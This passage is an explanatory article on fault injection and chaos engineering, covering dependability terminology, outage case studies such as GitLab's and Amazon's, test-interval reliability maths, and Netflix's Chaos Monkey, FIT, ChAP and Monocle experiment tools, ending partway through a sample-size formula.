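# Chaos engineering and fault injection: finding hidden faults in computer systems and AI agents before they cause failures

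## What is fault injection, and why break a system that works?

Fault injection means deliberately putting a fault into a computer system, or imitating the effects of one, to see how the rest of the system responds. Engineers have done this to hardware since the 1970s. Chaos engineering, a newer form of fault injection, spread among large internet companies after Netflix wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random. In a chaos experiment, engineers state what they expect the whole system to do when a part breaks. Then they break that part, often while customers are using the service, and check whether the system does what they expected.

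The reason to inject faults into a working system is that large systems have spare parts and emergency procedures that sit idle most of the time. An idle part can break without anyone noticing, and people usually find out only when they need it.

### Fault, error and failure

For example, an online shop might have a main database server and a backup. An engineer moves the order records to a new disk and updates the settings on the main server but forgets the backup, which still points to the old disk. The mistake causes no problems until the main server fails eight months later. The shop then switches to the backup, which loads the eight-month-old records, and customers log in to find their recent orders gone.

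*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard terms for the steps of this story. A *fault* is the cause, here the wrong setting. An *error* is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, here the old records in the backup's memory. A *failure* is wrong service that a user can observe, here the missing orders. For eight months the wrong setting was a *latent fault* (the paper's term is "dormant"), present but not triggered. Many errors never become failures, because the system overwrites the bad data or never uses it. The labels also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. When the main server died, that was a failure of the server but a fault in the shop's system as a whole. Chaos engineers often use "fault" and "failure" interchangeably, though.

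GitLab, a company that hosts programmers' code, had a failure similar to the invented shop's. On January 31, 2017, an accidental deletion removed data from its primary database, and staff looked for a copy to restore. According to working notes that GitLab (2017) published the next day, they found no database dumps, because the program that made them had apparently been running in the wrong version, 9.2 instead of 9.6, and failing silently. The online storage that should have held other backups was also empty. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the site was down for many hours and permanently lost nearly seven hours of changes, affecting roughly 5,000 projects and 5,000 comments.

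### What a large service is made of

Customers see Netflix as one service. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes its internals as a collection of small services that run on thousands of servers and call one another over a network. One handles search, another works out how well a film matches the viewer's taste, and another records a thumbs up. Separate teams own the services and change them independently. Each call can go wrong because of a problem with a machine or a network link, but at Netflix the more common cause is a change by its own engineers that did not have the intended effect.

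The oldest defence is redundancy, which means keeping more copies of a part than the service needs. It works well only when the copies fail independently, because copies that share a weakness can all fail at once (a *common-mode failure*). In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on safety equipment, Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a group of three sensors, two of which must work. If a tenth of all failures hit all three sensors together, these shared failures account for about 87% of the average probability that the group is out of action.

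Other defences govern the calls between services. A *timeout* is the longest that the calling service will wait for a reply. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends choosing a tolerable rate of false alarms, say 0.1%, and setting the timeout so that 99.9% of replies arrive before it expires. A *retry* sends the request again, which helps when the trouble is brief or confined to one machine. But retries can also overload a service that is already struggling. If a customer's request passes through five layers of services and each layer makes three attempts, a struggling database at the bottom receives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 times its normal load. Clients therefore wait longer between attempts and add a random delay so that they do not all retry at once.

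When retrying does not help, a service can use a *fallback*, a simpler response that does not need the broken part. If Netflix cannot produce a row of films chosen for one viewer, it shows a row of popular films. A *circuit breaker* stops all calls to a failing service once errors pass a threshold, so the caller does not have to wait and the failing service has a chance to recover.

### Why the defences hide faults

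The happy path is the sequence of steps a program runs when nothing goes wrong. Timeouts and fallbacks are outside it and run less often. Basiri and colleagues had less confidence in these mechanisms, and give this as a key reason for building Netflix's experiment platform. A fallback doesn't run when nothing fails, so normal operation doesn't show whether it has a bug.

Defences that do run can also hide faults. If a service keeps three copies of a server and two of them fail, the third keeps working and customers notice nothing, but one more failure would cause an outage. Avižienis and colleagues warn that such masking can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy, so practical designs usually combine it with error detection.

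AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes how a safeguard turned a minor failure into an outage of Amazon's shop in about 2001. The website had begun to show delivery times for every product. The database holding them could not keep up, so engineers put a cache, a store of recent answers, on each web server. They also wrote a fallback that made the web server ask the database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every web server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. This took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses, which depended on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the delivery times. Breaking one cache on purpose would not have exposed the fault, because the trouble appeared only when many caches failed together.

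A safety mechanism that is used often can still contain an undetected fault. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, has a killswitch for disabling a misbehaving rule in its traffic filters. According to Cloudflare, staff had used the switch successfully in earlier incidents, but never on a rule whose action was "execute". When they did so in December 2025, later code looked for a result that the skipped rule had not produced, and crashed. The fault had been in the code for many years. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) discusses the episode under the heading "Burned by a system designed to improve reliability".

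*A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2018) gives a rougher idea of how much emergency code is unsound. The researchers forced errors at 339 places in three large Java applications where a programmer had written code to handle an error. The emergency code kept the application behaving normally in only 18 of them. The researchers identified 34 as the weakest, likely to make a later failure very hard for developers to trace. The remaining places are not all defects, since the programmer may have intended a visible change or a log entry.

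AWS and Netflix deal differently with fallbacks that rarely run. AWS advises engineers to avoid fallbacks almost entirely and, where one is essential, to run it all the time alongside the normal method. Netflix keeps its fallbacks and deliberately causes failures to make them run. The AWS approach is probably sounder where a company has the resources for it, but many emergency measures make no sense in normal operation, so engineers have to create the emergency to test them.

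### How long a break stays hidden

Engineers at chemical plants face the same problem with safety valves. A valve that shuts when pressure climbs too high may not move for years, and a stuck valve looks the same as a working one. The engineers therefore run proof tests, in which they make the valve close at regular intervals and repair it if it does not. In *TPK4120*, a summary of university lectures on reliability, Vatn (2022) derives how effective a given test schedule is.

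Suppose a backup breaks unnoticed at a rate of L times a year, and someone tests it every T years and repairs any break at once. The probability that it is already broken t years after a test is 1 − e^(−Lt). This starts at zero, climbs until the next test and drops back to zero, which gives a graph like the teeth of a saw. The average over one interval is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−Lt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−LT)) / (LT).

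For small LT, the answer is close to LT/2, because a break falls on average halfway between two tests and so goes unnoticed for half an interval. The first column of results below uses L = 0.5, or one break every two years on average.

| Time between tests | Share of time broken and unnoticed | Same, plus one hour out of service per test |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 21% | 21% |
| One month | 2.1% | 2.2% |
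| One week | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| One day | 0.07% | 4.2% |

With yearly tests, the shop has no working backup for about eleven weeks in the average year, and nobody knows which weeks. With daily tests, that falls to six hours. The last column also accounts for the time a part may be unavailable during a test, as *Availability of Systems* (Zio, 2024) does. If each test takes an hour, daily testing is worse than weekly, and the best interval is about eight days. *Availability of Systems* also accounts for testers who leave the part disabled by mistake. Chaos engineers face the same trade-off, since an experiment can cause an outage.

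All these figures assume that the test detects the break. A test that checks only whether the backup server answers would pass the shop's backup every day for eight months. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, call a dangerous break that the proof test does not reveal a test-independent failure. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), guidance from an industry group concerned with safety equipment, counts such breaks over the equipment's whole service life instead of the test interval. Suppose the daily test misses one kind of break in ten, and the backup serves for four years before replacement. Those missed breaks alone would leave it out of action for about 9% of the time on average, even if the test ran every hour. That is more than a hundred times the 0.07% in the table.

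The formula also assumes that breaks occur at a constant rate, independently of when the backup is needed. This is a reasonable approximation for valves, but software tends to break when somebody changes it, so testing after every change is more useful than spreading the same number of tests evenly through the year. And as Amazon's caches illustrate, a fallback can do harm under the same conditions that trigger it.

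### From circuit boards to operating systems

Fault injection grew out of research on computers that had to keep running when parts of them broke, such as those aboard deep space probes, where no one can make repairs. By about 1970 researchers had methods for masking faults, detecting errors and recovering from them, and they used the term "coverage" for the probability that a machine recovers once a fault has occurred. Measuring coverage by waiting for natural breakdowns is slow, so experimenters in the 1970s caused faults deliberately. At first they shorted connections on a circuit board and watched what the machine did. Later they built equipment to bombard chosen areas of a board with radiation.

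Researchers then found that software could produce similar effects. A tool named Ferrari interrupted a running program and corrupted its state. Experiments with it showed that how well a system detected errors depended on the type of fault and where it struck. Another tool, FTAPE, used a special disk driver to corrupt data on its way to and from the disk. In the 1990s, the Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University called operating systems' standard functions with invalid values and crashed some of the systems completely. Other researchers plant known bugs in a program's code to measure how many the testers catch.

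### How it differs from other tests

An ordinary software test supplies an input and compares the output with the right answer, assuming the rest of the system is healthy. A load test raises the number of requests until something slows down or fails. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs. In all of these, the tester varies what comes in from outside. In a typical fault injection, the requests are normal and the tester changes the condition of some part the system relies on. These categories overlap. Some writers count fuzzing as a kind of fault injection, and an article in ACM Queue describes tests that Amazon runs before software goes into use, which simulate the failure of one participant at a chosen stage of an exchange between machines.

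Chaos engineering differs from older fault injection mainly in its setting. According to Zhang and colleagues, it uses the live system, at full size and with real traffic, while older work usually took place in a laboratory. Working on a live system puts customers at risk and limits what engineers can observe, since they normally cannot read, say, the contents of a processor's registers.

Some of the systems engineers now test this way contain AI agents. An *AI agent* is a language model that acts in several steps by calling tools and reading their results. A *tool call* is a structured request from the agent to outside software, together with the reply. An agent handling a refund might make one call to look up the order and another to send the money back. Either call can time out or return an error, just like a call between two services at Netflix. A programmer decides in advance how an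 ordinary service handles a failed call, but much of an agent's response depends on what the model generates after reading the reply.

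## How did Netflix come to shut down its own servers?

Around the end of 2009, Netflix began moving its service from its own data centres to servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each rented server is a virtual machine, a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate computer. In Netflix's *5 Lessons We've Learned Using AWS* (2010), John Ciancutti explained that a single machine had rarely failed in the old data centres, so a program could reasonably keep a customer's session details in one server's memory, even though the session would be lost if that server failed. He knew that individual servers would fail more often at Amazon, but he hadn't thought through how this would affect programs written that way.

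Ciancutti's post of 16 December 2010 was the first public mention of Chaos Monkey, though he gave it only a few lines. Chaos Monkey was one of the first systems that Netflix's engineers built on Amazon's cloud, and they designed it to keep testing whether the service could survive a failure.

Netflix had applied for a patent on the idea three months earlier, on 20 September 2010. *Techniques for assessing the resiliency of a distribution computing service* (2018) lists Gregory Orzell and Yury Izrailevsky as the inventors. The abstract of the European version, *Validating the Resiliency of Networked Applications* (2021), describes a program that watches the running servers and "at unspecified intervals, picks one and terminates it". Some later accounts date the tool to 2011 and credit other people, but the filing makes Orzell and Izrailevsky the best-documented originators. The inventors listed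 on a patent may not be the people who wrote the program, though, and Ciancutti credited only "our engineers".

### How Chaos Monkey picks a server

Netflix runs each service on one or more groups of identical servers, which Amazon calls auto-scaling groups. Amazon's software adds servers to a group when traffic rises, removes them when it falls, and replaces any that stop working. Any server in a group can do the work of any other, so customers should notice nothing when one disappears, and Chaos Monkey tests whether that is true.

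*Chaos Monkey released by Netflix* (2012) describes how the program looks in these groups for servers to shut down. Once an hour it decides at random whether to shut one down, and if so it tells Amazon to do it. The team that owns a service can change the probability or opt out. According to a post on AWS's open-source blog, each shutdown checked that the service kept nothing important on one machine and that the group replaced the lost server automatically. Josh Evans, then Netflix's director of operations engineering, told network operators in his slide presentation *Embracing Failure* that automatic replacement worked, but programs that stored data on the server caused problems.

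Chaos Monkey shuts down servers at random, but only during working hours. Netflix explained why in a July 2011 post, *The Netflix Simian Army*, by Izrailevsky and Ariel Tseitlin. They compared a backup server to a spare tyre, which a driver could test by puncturing a tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon and fitting the spare. This would be tiresome with a car, but software can do the equivalent almost for free. A forty-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours in a week, so most natural breakdowns happen when few engineers are at work. Chaos Monkey makes some of these problems show up while engineers are there to fix them.

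Netflix runs the program on its live service because it had learned little from imitations of that service. Before committing to Amazon, engineers built test systems there and sent them simulated traffic. Ciancutti wrote that this helped them choose Amazon but was less useful for designing the new system. They found the bottlenecks only when they copied all their real customer requests to the Amazon servers, and some designs that had looked wise on a whiteboard "turned out foolish at big scale". Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) add in *Chaos Engineering* that Netflix cannot reproduce its entire architecture for a test.

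### Why engineers build differently

Chaos Monkey also gives engineers a reason to prepare for failures. An engineer with a new feature to finish can easily put off preparing for a breakdown that may be months away. Netflix's chaos team wrote in *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015) that it could rely on engineers to build services that survive the loss of a server if the engineers expected servers to fail.

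Suppose a server breaks down once every three years on average, so a group of six loses one about every six months. If Chaos Monkey shuts down a server in that group once a week on average, a program that cannot survive the loss will probably fail within weeks of its launch, while the people who wrote it still remember how it works. They also know in advance that servers will be shut down, so it is less trouble to design for the loss from the start than to fix the program later.

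Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, went through something similar by accident. Jeff Atwood described it in *Working with the Chaos Monkey*, a 2011 post on his blog, Coding Horror. Every few days, one of the company's servers stopped responding to the network, and for months nobody could work out why. Meanwhile, the staff added a second server wherever an essential job depended on only one, wrote fallbacks and removed unnecessary dependencies. Atwood concluded that the unexplained fault had done them "a big favor".

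Basiri and colleagues report that designing for the loss of a server became routine for all Netflix engineers. Nobody compared them with teams that weren't exposed to Chaos Monkey, and the move to Amazon would have encouraged the same habit anyway. Still, the Stack Exchange case suggests that frequent failures can change how people build, even when nobody intends the failures. But they only give engineers a reason to prepare for the kind of failure that keeps happening. An engineer who expects to lose one server every week has no new reason to prepare for the loss of a whole data centre.

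Netflix released Chaos Monkey's source code on 30 July 2012, and LinuxInsider's *Netflix Releases Chaos Monkey Into the Wild* described it as a way to test systems in real-world conditions. A second version followed in October 2016. According to InfoQ's *Chaos Monkey 2.0 Runs via Spinnaker* (2016), it works through Spinnaker, a program that installs new software and tracks where each service runs. This lets it shut down servers on Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Amazon's.

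### The rest of the Simian Army

By July 2011, Netflix was planning a group of such programs, which it called the Simian Army. Several inspected its systems. Conformity Monkey, for example, shut down servers that broke the company's rules, such as those outside an auto-scaling group, and Janitor Monkey removed unused resources. Others simulated larger or subtler failures than the loss of a server. Izrailevsky and Tseitlin wrote that much of the army "remains an aspiration".

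Chaos Gorilla simulates the loss of an *availability zone*, which is one or more of the data centres in an Amazon region. Netflix spread its servers over three zones. If one fails, each of the others must carry half the traffic instead of a third, an increase of 50%. Evans reported that some groups did not have enough servers ready for the extra load, and that some programs were not set up to call services in another zone. In other cases the timeouts did not match, and a fallback took over when the system should have switched to a healthy zone. Killing one server at a time would probably have missed these faults, because the rest of the zone keeps working. The exercise was hard to run because it involved hundreds of groups and thousands of servers. For a time, Netflix used a gentler version instead, in which engineers moved traffic out of the zone in stages.

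Chaos Kong simulates the loss of an entire region, such as all of Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia. A regional failure had already hurt Netflix on Christmas Eve 2012, when an Amazon service broke. Netflix cannot switch off an Amazon region, so its engineers redirect one region's customers to the others, as if that region had failed. They watch how many videos customers start each second. If the exercise goes well, this number falls in one region and rises elsewhere, while the total follows its usual curve. Basiri and colleagues report that Netflix runs the exercise once a month.

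Evans was pleased with Chaos Kong ("It works!") but listed ways it was easier than a real disaster. The engineers moved customers out in stages, whereas in a real disaster a region might stop without warning. The exercise also did not simulate "split brain", in which a region loses contact with the others but keeps running, so both sides accept changes that later conflict.

### Why Latency Monkey was too dangerous

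Latency Monkey makes a service reply late or with an error instead of shutting it down. A long enough delay can imitate a service that is completely dead. Tseitlin was also one of the four inventors on a Netflix patent application for the technique, *Method and system for evaluating the resiliency of a distributed computing service* (Kamath, Sadhu and colleagues, 2015).

A late reply can do more harm than a missing server, because the caller has to wait. The number of requests in progress equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. A service that makes 1,000 calls a second to another service and normally waits 0.05 seconds for each reply has 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 calls open at once. Adding half a second of delay raises that to 1,000 × 0.55 = 550. If the service has room for only 200 open calls, it runs out, and its own callers start to wait. Basiri and colleagues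 describe a failure of this kind at Netflix, in which a program put its requests to an overloaded service in a queue with no size limit. The queue grew until the program ran out of memory and failed too.

Hahn (2018) says in *Incident Management at Netflix Velocity* that a Latency Monkey test that Netflix's staff had thought safe "went completely off the rails". The slides for another Hahn talk, *Failure at Netflix Velocity*, open with the message "Cannot Connect to the Netflix Service" and later show how the engineers increased the delay. They began by adding 50 milliseconds to 1% of calls, then to half, then to all of them. Next they added 250 milliseconds to a quarter of calls and again worked up to all. They then added 500 milliseconds to half the calls, and the next slide shows the share back at zero. A later slide sets the share to minus 50% and the delay to minus 500 milliseconds,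 which seems to be a joke about an outage that continued after the delay was removed.

Hochstein's slide deck *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix* calls Latency Monkey "too dangerous" without elaborating, but the tool's design suggests why. As Evans describes it, Latency Monkey ran on the server receiving the calls and selected them by type or by percentage. Engineers could not confine the harm to a few chosen customers. Even 1% of the calls to a busy service may come from many people, and delays at one service can slow other services that nobody meant to test. Latency Monkey did expose hidden faults, including fallbacks that failed and dependencies that a service's owners didn't know about. Netflix later built a tool that injects delays and errors only into requests from selected customers.

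### Two real emergencies

In late September 2014, AWS announced that it had to reboot about a tenth of its servers to fix a security flaw. This threatened Netflix's databases in particular, because a replacement database server, unlike an ordinary one, needs its data before it can start work. Netflix used a database program called Cassandra, which kept three copies of all data on different machines. A year earlier, Netflix's *Introducing Chaos to C* (2013) had announced that the company was running Chaos Monkey on these servers too. To prepare, Netflix's engineers had written software that detected a failed database server, started a new one and copied the missing data to it from the others. At first this software raised false alarms and needed human help, and the engineers improved it over the following months.

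Netflix (2014) reported that 218 of its more than 2,700 Cassandra servers rebooted and 22 of those did not come back. The software replaced all 22 with little human help, and the service had no downtime that weekend. The company wrote that without Chaos Monkey the story "would have ended much differently".

The episode is good evidence that the repair software worked on real breakdowns, but weaker evidence that it prevented an outage. Netflix kept three copies of its data, so customers might have noticed nothing even if staff had replaced the 22 servers by hand. Netflix also had advance warning and a list of the servers at risk, and its staff kept watch all weekend. Bruce Wong, who managed chaos engineering at Netflix, said in InfoQ's *How Netflix Handled the Reboot of 218 Cassandra Nodes* (2014) that they had even rebooted one database server beforehand to see what would happen. He also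 said that Chaos Gorilla had once removed 33% of the company's machines, but that nobody had tried removing 10% one by one over several days.

The second emergency, on Sunday 20 September 2015, tested Chaos Kong. An Amazon database service failed in Northern Virginia, as did more than 20 other Amazon services that depended on it. Large websites were intermittently unavailable for six to eight hours. Netflix wrote that it had "a brief availability blip" in the region but avoided any significant impact by sending customers elsewhere. It credited the Chaos Kong exercises.

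TechRepublic's *AWS outage* lists Netflix users among those who had trouble reaching content, so Netflix did not escape entirely. Netflix did not publish how long the disruption lasted or how many customers it affected. The timing also helped, because the trouble began at 2:19 a.m. Pacific time (Darrow, 2015, *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers*), far from the evening peak, when the remaining regions would have had much more traffic to absorb. Even so, a company that moves a region's customers once a month has probably fixed most of the problems that would arise when a real outage forces it to move them.

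### When random killing found little more

Hochstein recalls that by the time he joined Netflix, Chaos Monkey had already exposed the weaknesses that appear when a single server stops, so it had little left to find. Evans also concluded that surviving the loss of one server was "not enough".

Netflix still kept the program running on weekdays, because its engineers change the system hundreds of times a day and any change can bring back a fault they had already fixed. Chaos Monkey can catch a new service that stores its data on only one machine, but not a fault like the one in Amazon's shop, described earlier, which stayed hidden until many caches failed together.

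Shutting down servers at random also imitates only a small share of what goes wrong. *Chaos Engineering*, an O'Reilly book by members of Netflix's team, says that hardware breakdowns are not a common cause of downtime. Netflix shut down servers because they do often fail, turning one off takes little effort, and a broken machine is an easy way to introduce engineers to the method.

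## How is a controlled experiment run on live users?

When Chaos Monkey shuts down a server and a service goes down with it, engineers can easily guess the cause. Slow replies and scattered errors are harder to trace to an experiment, because a service as large as Netflix always has some of both and the number of people watching changes from minute to minute. Netflix's engineers therefore borrowed a method from clinical trials. They cause a fault for one random group of customers, leave a similar group alone, and compare how many people in each can still start a video.

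### The published principles

Netflix's chaos team published its method online in *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last updated in March 2019. Engineers first define the *steady state*, a measurable output that shows the system is behaving normally. They predict that this output will stay the same in both the control group and the experimental group. Then they introduce a realistic event, such as a server crash or a broken network connection, and try to disprove the prediction by looking for a difference between the groups.

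The document adds five principles for doing this well. Engineers should build the hypothesis around the steady state, vary realistic events, experiment on the live system, automate the experiments to run continuously, and minimise the *blast radius*, the share of users, data or machines that an experiment can harm. An earlier article, *Chaos Engineering* by Basiri and colleagues, lists only the first four.

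Netflix's steady state is the number of videos that customers successfully start each second, which the company calls SPS. Basiri and colleagues explain the choice in their O'Reilly book. Amazon can watch its sales, but Netflix customers pay by the month, so revenue does not fall when the service breaks. Calls to customer service reveal unhappy customers too slowly. SPS responds within seconds and follows much the same curve every day, so engineers plot it over the previous week's figures and look for differences. They care less about measures like processor load, because a busy processor may not affect any customer.

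The book also advises engineers to run an experiment only if they expect the system to pass. If they already know that a fallback is broken, they should fix it first rather than hurt customers to confirm it. They should use the live system because a copy holds different data, receives invented requests and lacks the outside services the real one depends on. Experiments are automated because engineers change the live system every day, so results go out of date.

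### Failing only some requests

Netflix engineers built Failure Injection Testing (FIT) to run such experiments because their earlier tool, Latency Monkey, could not limit the harm to chosen customers. FIT works inside the program that makes a call instead of the one that receives it.

Most of Netflix's services were Java programs that used the same libraries to call one another. The engineers added points in those libraries where FIT could inject faults. When a request arrives from a customer's device, the server that first receives it can attach a label, such as "fail calls to the bookmarks service". Each service passes the label along with any further calls it makes for that request. If a call matches the label, the library either returns an error instead of making the call or delays the call. The bookmarks service runs normally for everyone else.

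In the smallest possible case, which Hochstein describes, FIT fails these calls for a single account, so an engineer can check a fallback on her own phone. But some problems appear only when many calls fail, so Netflix also used FIT on larger shares of its traffic, such as 10%. Injecting too many failures hurt customers unnecessarily, while injecting too few left engineers unable to tell whether the experiment had caused a small dip in the graph. Nora Jones, then an engineer on the team, recalled in her talk *Testing in production the Netflix way* that in the early days the engineers would start an experiment, cross their fingers, and sit together watching the graphs.

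FIT could imitate only errors and delays. Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues (2016) argue in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* that these represent many kinds of failure, because a service with a bug usually returns errors and a service short of memory or processing power usually slows down. But FIT could not affect the calls that a service makes while starting up, because no customer request triggers them. Netflix also later had an incident in which a service's servers were missing from the company's internal directory, a failure that FIT's errors had not imitated.

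### The bookmarks experiment

The Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP) added the control group. Basiri and colleagues give the example of bookmarks, the service that stores where a viewer stopped watching. Losing it should only inconvenience viewers, so the hypothesis is that they can still start videos when every call to bookmarks fails.

An engineer fills in a form, naming the calls that should fail and the service to observe. In this example, the service to observe is the API service, which runs on 180 servers, handles requests from customers' devices and calls the bookmarks service. ChAP starts a control group and an experimental group with the same software and settings as the 180 servers. Each group has two new servers, about 1% of the original number. The control group gets new servers too, because servers that have just started may behave differently from ones that have run for days.

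At first the new servers receive no traffic. ChAP then starts the experiment at the front-door server, which randomly assigns 1% of active users to each group. The front-door server labels each request from these users so that it goes to the pair of servers for that user's group. The labels on experimental users' requests also make FIT fail the calls to bookmarks. The remaining 98% of users keep using the ordinary 180 servers.

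Running the experiment on separate servers imitates an outage more realistically, because every bookmark call on the two experimental servers fails. If ChAP had spread the experimental users across all 180 servers, only about 1% of the bookmark calls on each server would have failed. That would show whether the fallback works for a single request, but it would probably not trip a circuit breaker or use up a server's capacity. The separation also means that if the two servers seize up, mainly the people in the experiment suffer. Haley Tucker of Netflix's resilience team discussed the value of such tests on *Break Things on Purpose*, a podcast from Gremlin, which sells chaos engineering software. She said that at Netflix's size some service is nearly always using a fallback, so engineers have plenty of evidence about single fallbacks but know much less about what happens when a service returns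 only fallbacks.

ChAP also keeps each customer in the same group throughout the experiment. If it assigned each request to a group separately, a device whose request failed would probably retry, reach an ordinary server and succeed, so the fault would barely affect the count. Exposing the same customers to the fault every time makes it easier to detect but, as Tucker pointed out in the 2021 talk *A Sticky Situation*, also does those customers more harm.

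While the experiment runs, a fast counter reports video starts and errors for both groups every second. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data is about five minutes old, which is too slow for stopping an experiment that is harming customers. Most runs last 45 minutes to an hour. An early version diverted 0.3% of traffic for half an hour, and an engineer judged the graphs by eye. The later version passes the results to Kayenta, a program that Netflix also uses to check new software, which tests whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. Kayenta also compares the servers on measures such as processor load and response time, because a service may come close to failing before any customer notices. To clean up, ChAP withdraws its instructions to the front-door server, so that all requests return to the ordinary servers, and then deletes the four extra machines.

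If SPS is the same in both groups, the engineers can be more confident that losing bookmarks will not stop people watching. They learn less about how good the fallback is, because a start still counts as successful when the viewer has to search for her place in the film.

An experiment on 1% of users also cannot reproduce the extra load that a fallback may put on the rest of the system. Amazon's delivery-times fallback, which did harm only when every web server used it at once, would probably have passed a ChAP experiment. Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues describe a similar danger. Service C becomes overloaded and returns errors to B, B's fallback fails, and A responds by calling C directly, which makes the overload worse. ChAP could reveal B's broken fallback but probably not the overload that follows. To test for that overload, the O'Reilly book recommends working up from a few devices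 to a small share of users, and finally to an experiment on all traffic with no special servers, which is the most accurate test but also the most dangerous.

### Safeguards

Netflix limited the blast radius of ChAP experiments with four rules:

- Like Chaos Monkey, ChAP ran only in working hours, from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays.
- ChAP stopped an experiment early if it was doing customers too much harm.
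- All the experiments running at one time could affect at most 5% of the traffic in any of Netflix's three regions.
- No experiment ran while engineers were moving customers out of a troubled region, because the sudden shift in traffic would upset ChAP's assumptions about how many requests to expect.

The automatic stop used a cruder but much faster test than the final analysis. Tucker said that it usually acted within two or three minutes, compared with about 20 minutes for Netflix's ordinary checks on new software. Anyone at the company could also press a button that stopped every experiment. She told Gremlin that nobody should waste time during an outage debating whether an experiment was to blame. According to Jones, a failed experiment could not run again until somebody marked the problem as resolved.

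These rules did not always contain the damage. The O'Reilly book says that some experiments meant for a small percentage of users set off cascading failures that reached many more. Engineers had to make an emergency stop. The 5% cap limits how much traffic an experiment can tamper with, but those users' requests still pass through services that everyone shares. The book also notes that the Chernobyl disaster began with a test of a backup power source for the reactor's coolant pumps.

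### How Monocle chose experiments

At first, Netflix let each team design its own experiments, and few did. The chaos engineers met with teams to help them, but Hochstein reports that the teams did not adopt the tool afterwards. Jones said that designing even one good experiment took a long time, because the designer had to know which services called which, how long each call could wait and how often it would retry. That information was scattered across several systems.

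The chaos engineers therefore wrote Monocle, a program that collects this information and generates experiments from it. For each dependency (a service or data store that a program calls), it can generate three experiments. One makes the call fail, another delays the reply to just within the timeout, and the last delays it past the timeout. Because each service has many dependencies, Monocle needs a way to prioritize the experiments.

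It starts with a criticality score, which multiplies four numbers:

1. 100 if the dependency is a Hystrix command, or 1 if it is a plain network call. Hystrix is a Netflix library that wraps a call in a timeout, a fallback and a circuit breaker, and Monocle gives priority to testing these wrappers.
2. A number for how many incoming requests use the dependency: 0 for less than 0.1% of them, 10 for less than 1%, 100 for less than 10%, and 1,000 for anything above that.
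3. One plus the number of retries.
4. The number of connected parts, which for a wrapper means the network calls inside it.

Monocle multiplies this score by 3 if the experiment injects a failure, 2 if it injects a delay within the timeout, or 1 if it injects a delay longer than the timeout. It then multiplies the result by +1 if it rates the experiment safe and −1 if not. The table applies these rules to two invented dependencies, both wrapped and both safe to fail.

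| | Film recommendations | Gift-card balance |
|---|---|---|
| Hystrix wrapper | 100 | 100 |
| Share of requests | 40%, so 1,000 | 0.5%, so 10 |
| One plus retries | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Network calls inside | 2 | 1 |
| **Criticality (product)** | **400,000** | **3,000** |
| Outright failure (× 3) | 1,200,000 | 9,000 |
| Delay inside the timeout (× 2) | 800,000 | 6,000 |
| Delay past the timeout (× 1) | 400,000 | 3,000 |

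Monocle would run all three experiments on recommendations before any on gift cards. Most of the difference in score comes from the share of requests, which can change the score a hundredfold, while an extra retry adds far less.

Monocle runs only experiments with a score above zero. If the gift-card wrapper had no fallback, the score for failing it would be negative, and Monocle would warn the team about the missing fallback instead of running the experiment on customers. But if fewer than 0.1% of requests used the gift-card service, its score would be zero, and Monocle would never test it, however important it was to the people who needed it. To judge whether a failure is safe, Monocle also checks whether there is evidence that the fallback has worked before. This protects customers, but it favours experiments on fallbacks that are already known to have worked.

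### What the experiments found

Basiri and colleagues report that Monocle's experiments revealed several misconfigured timeouts, and services that were more important than their owners had intended. They don't say how many experiments they ran or how many faults they found, so nobody outside Netflix can work out how often an experiment found a fault or how many outages the work prevented.

One reported experiment added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a wrapped call. Each wrapper has a fixed set of threads (ten by default), and each thread can handle only one call at a time. The delayed calls tied up all the threads, so the wrapper rejected new calls and returned the fallback instead. After enough rejections, the wrapper's circuit breaker opened, and for a while every caller got the fallback, even when threads were free.

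Some invented figures show why. If a reply normally takes 0.05 seconds, ten threads can handle 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 calls a second. Adding 0.9 seconds of delay cuts that to 10 ÷ 0.95, or about 10. The timeout should have freed the threads by abandoning slow calls, but the team had set it far above the time that 99% of replies took. The team responded by shortening the timeout. With a timeout of 0.2 seconds, for example, the wrapper could get through at least 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 calls a second, with the slow ones going to the fallback. Neither setting was wrong by itself, so testing either one alone would probably have missed the problem.

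Jones also describes a team that experimented on a fallback that rarely ran in normal operation and found a fault in it before it could cause an outage. Another team did not know why a sign-up page sometimes switched to its fallback when engineers released software at night. The team reproduced the problem by adding 500 milliseconds of delay and found its cause in the logs.

Monocle exposed some faults before any experiment ran by showing the settings side by side. In one case, a wrapper timed out after one second, but the network call inside it could take up to four seconds, including retries, so any attempt made after the first second was useless. Jones did not blame the engineers, who had to keep settings in several places consistent. She said that once her team had learned to recognise such patterns, it needed fewer experiments on live users.

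### How many users it takes to see a fault

A small blast radius makes faults harder to detect. The following illustration uses a standard formula for comparing two percentages, not Netflix's own analysis. Suppose 99.9% of users normally manage to start a video, and a fault lowers this to 99.8%. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two success rates. The number of users needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

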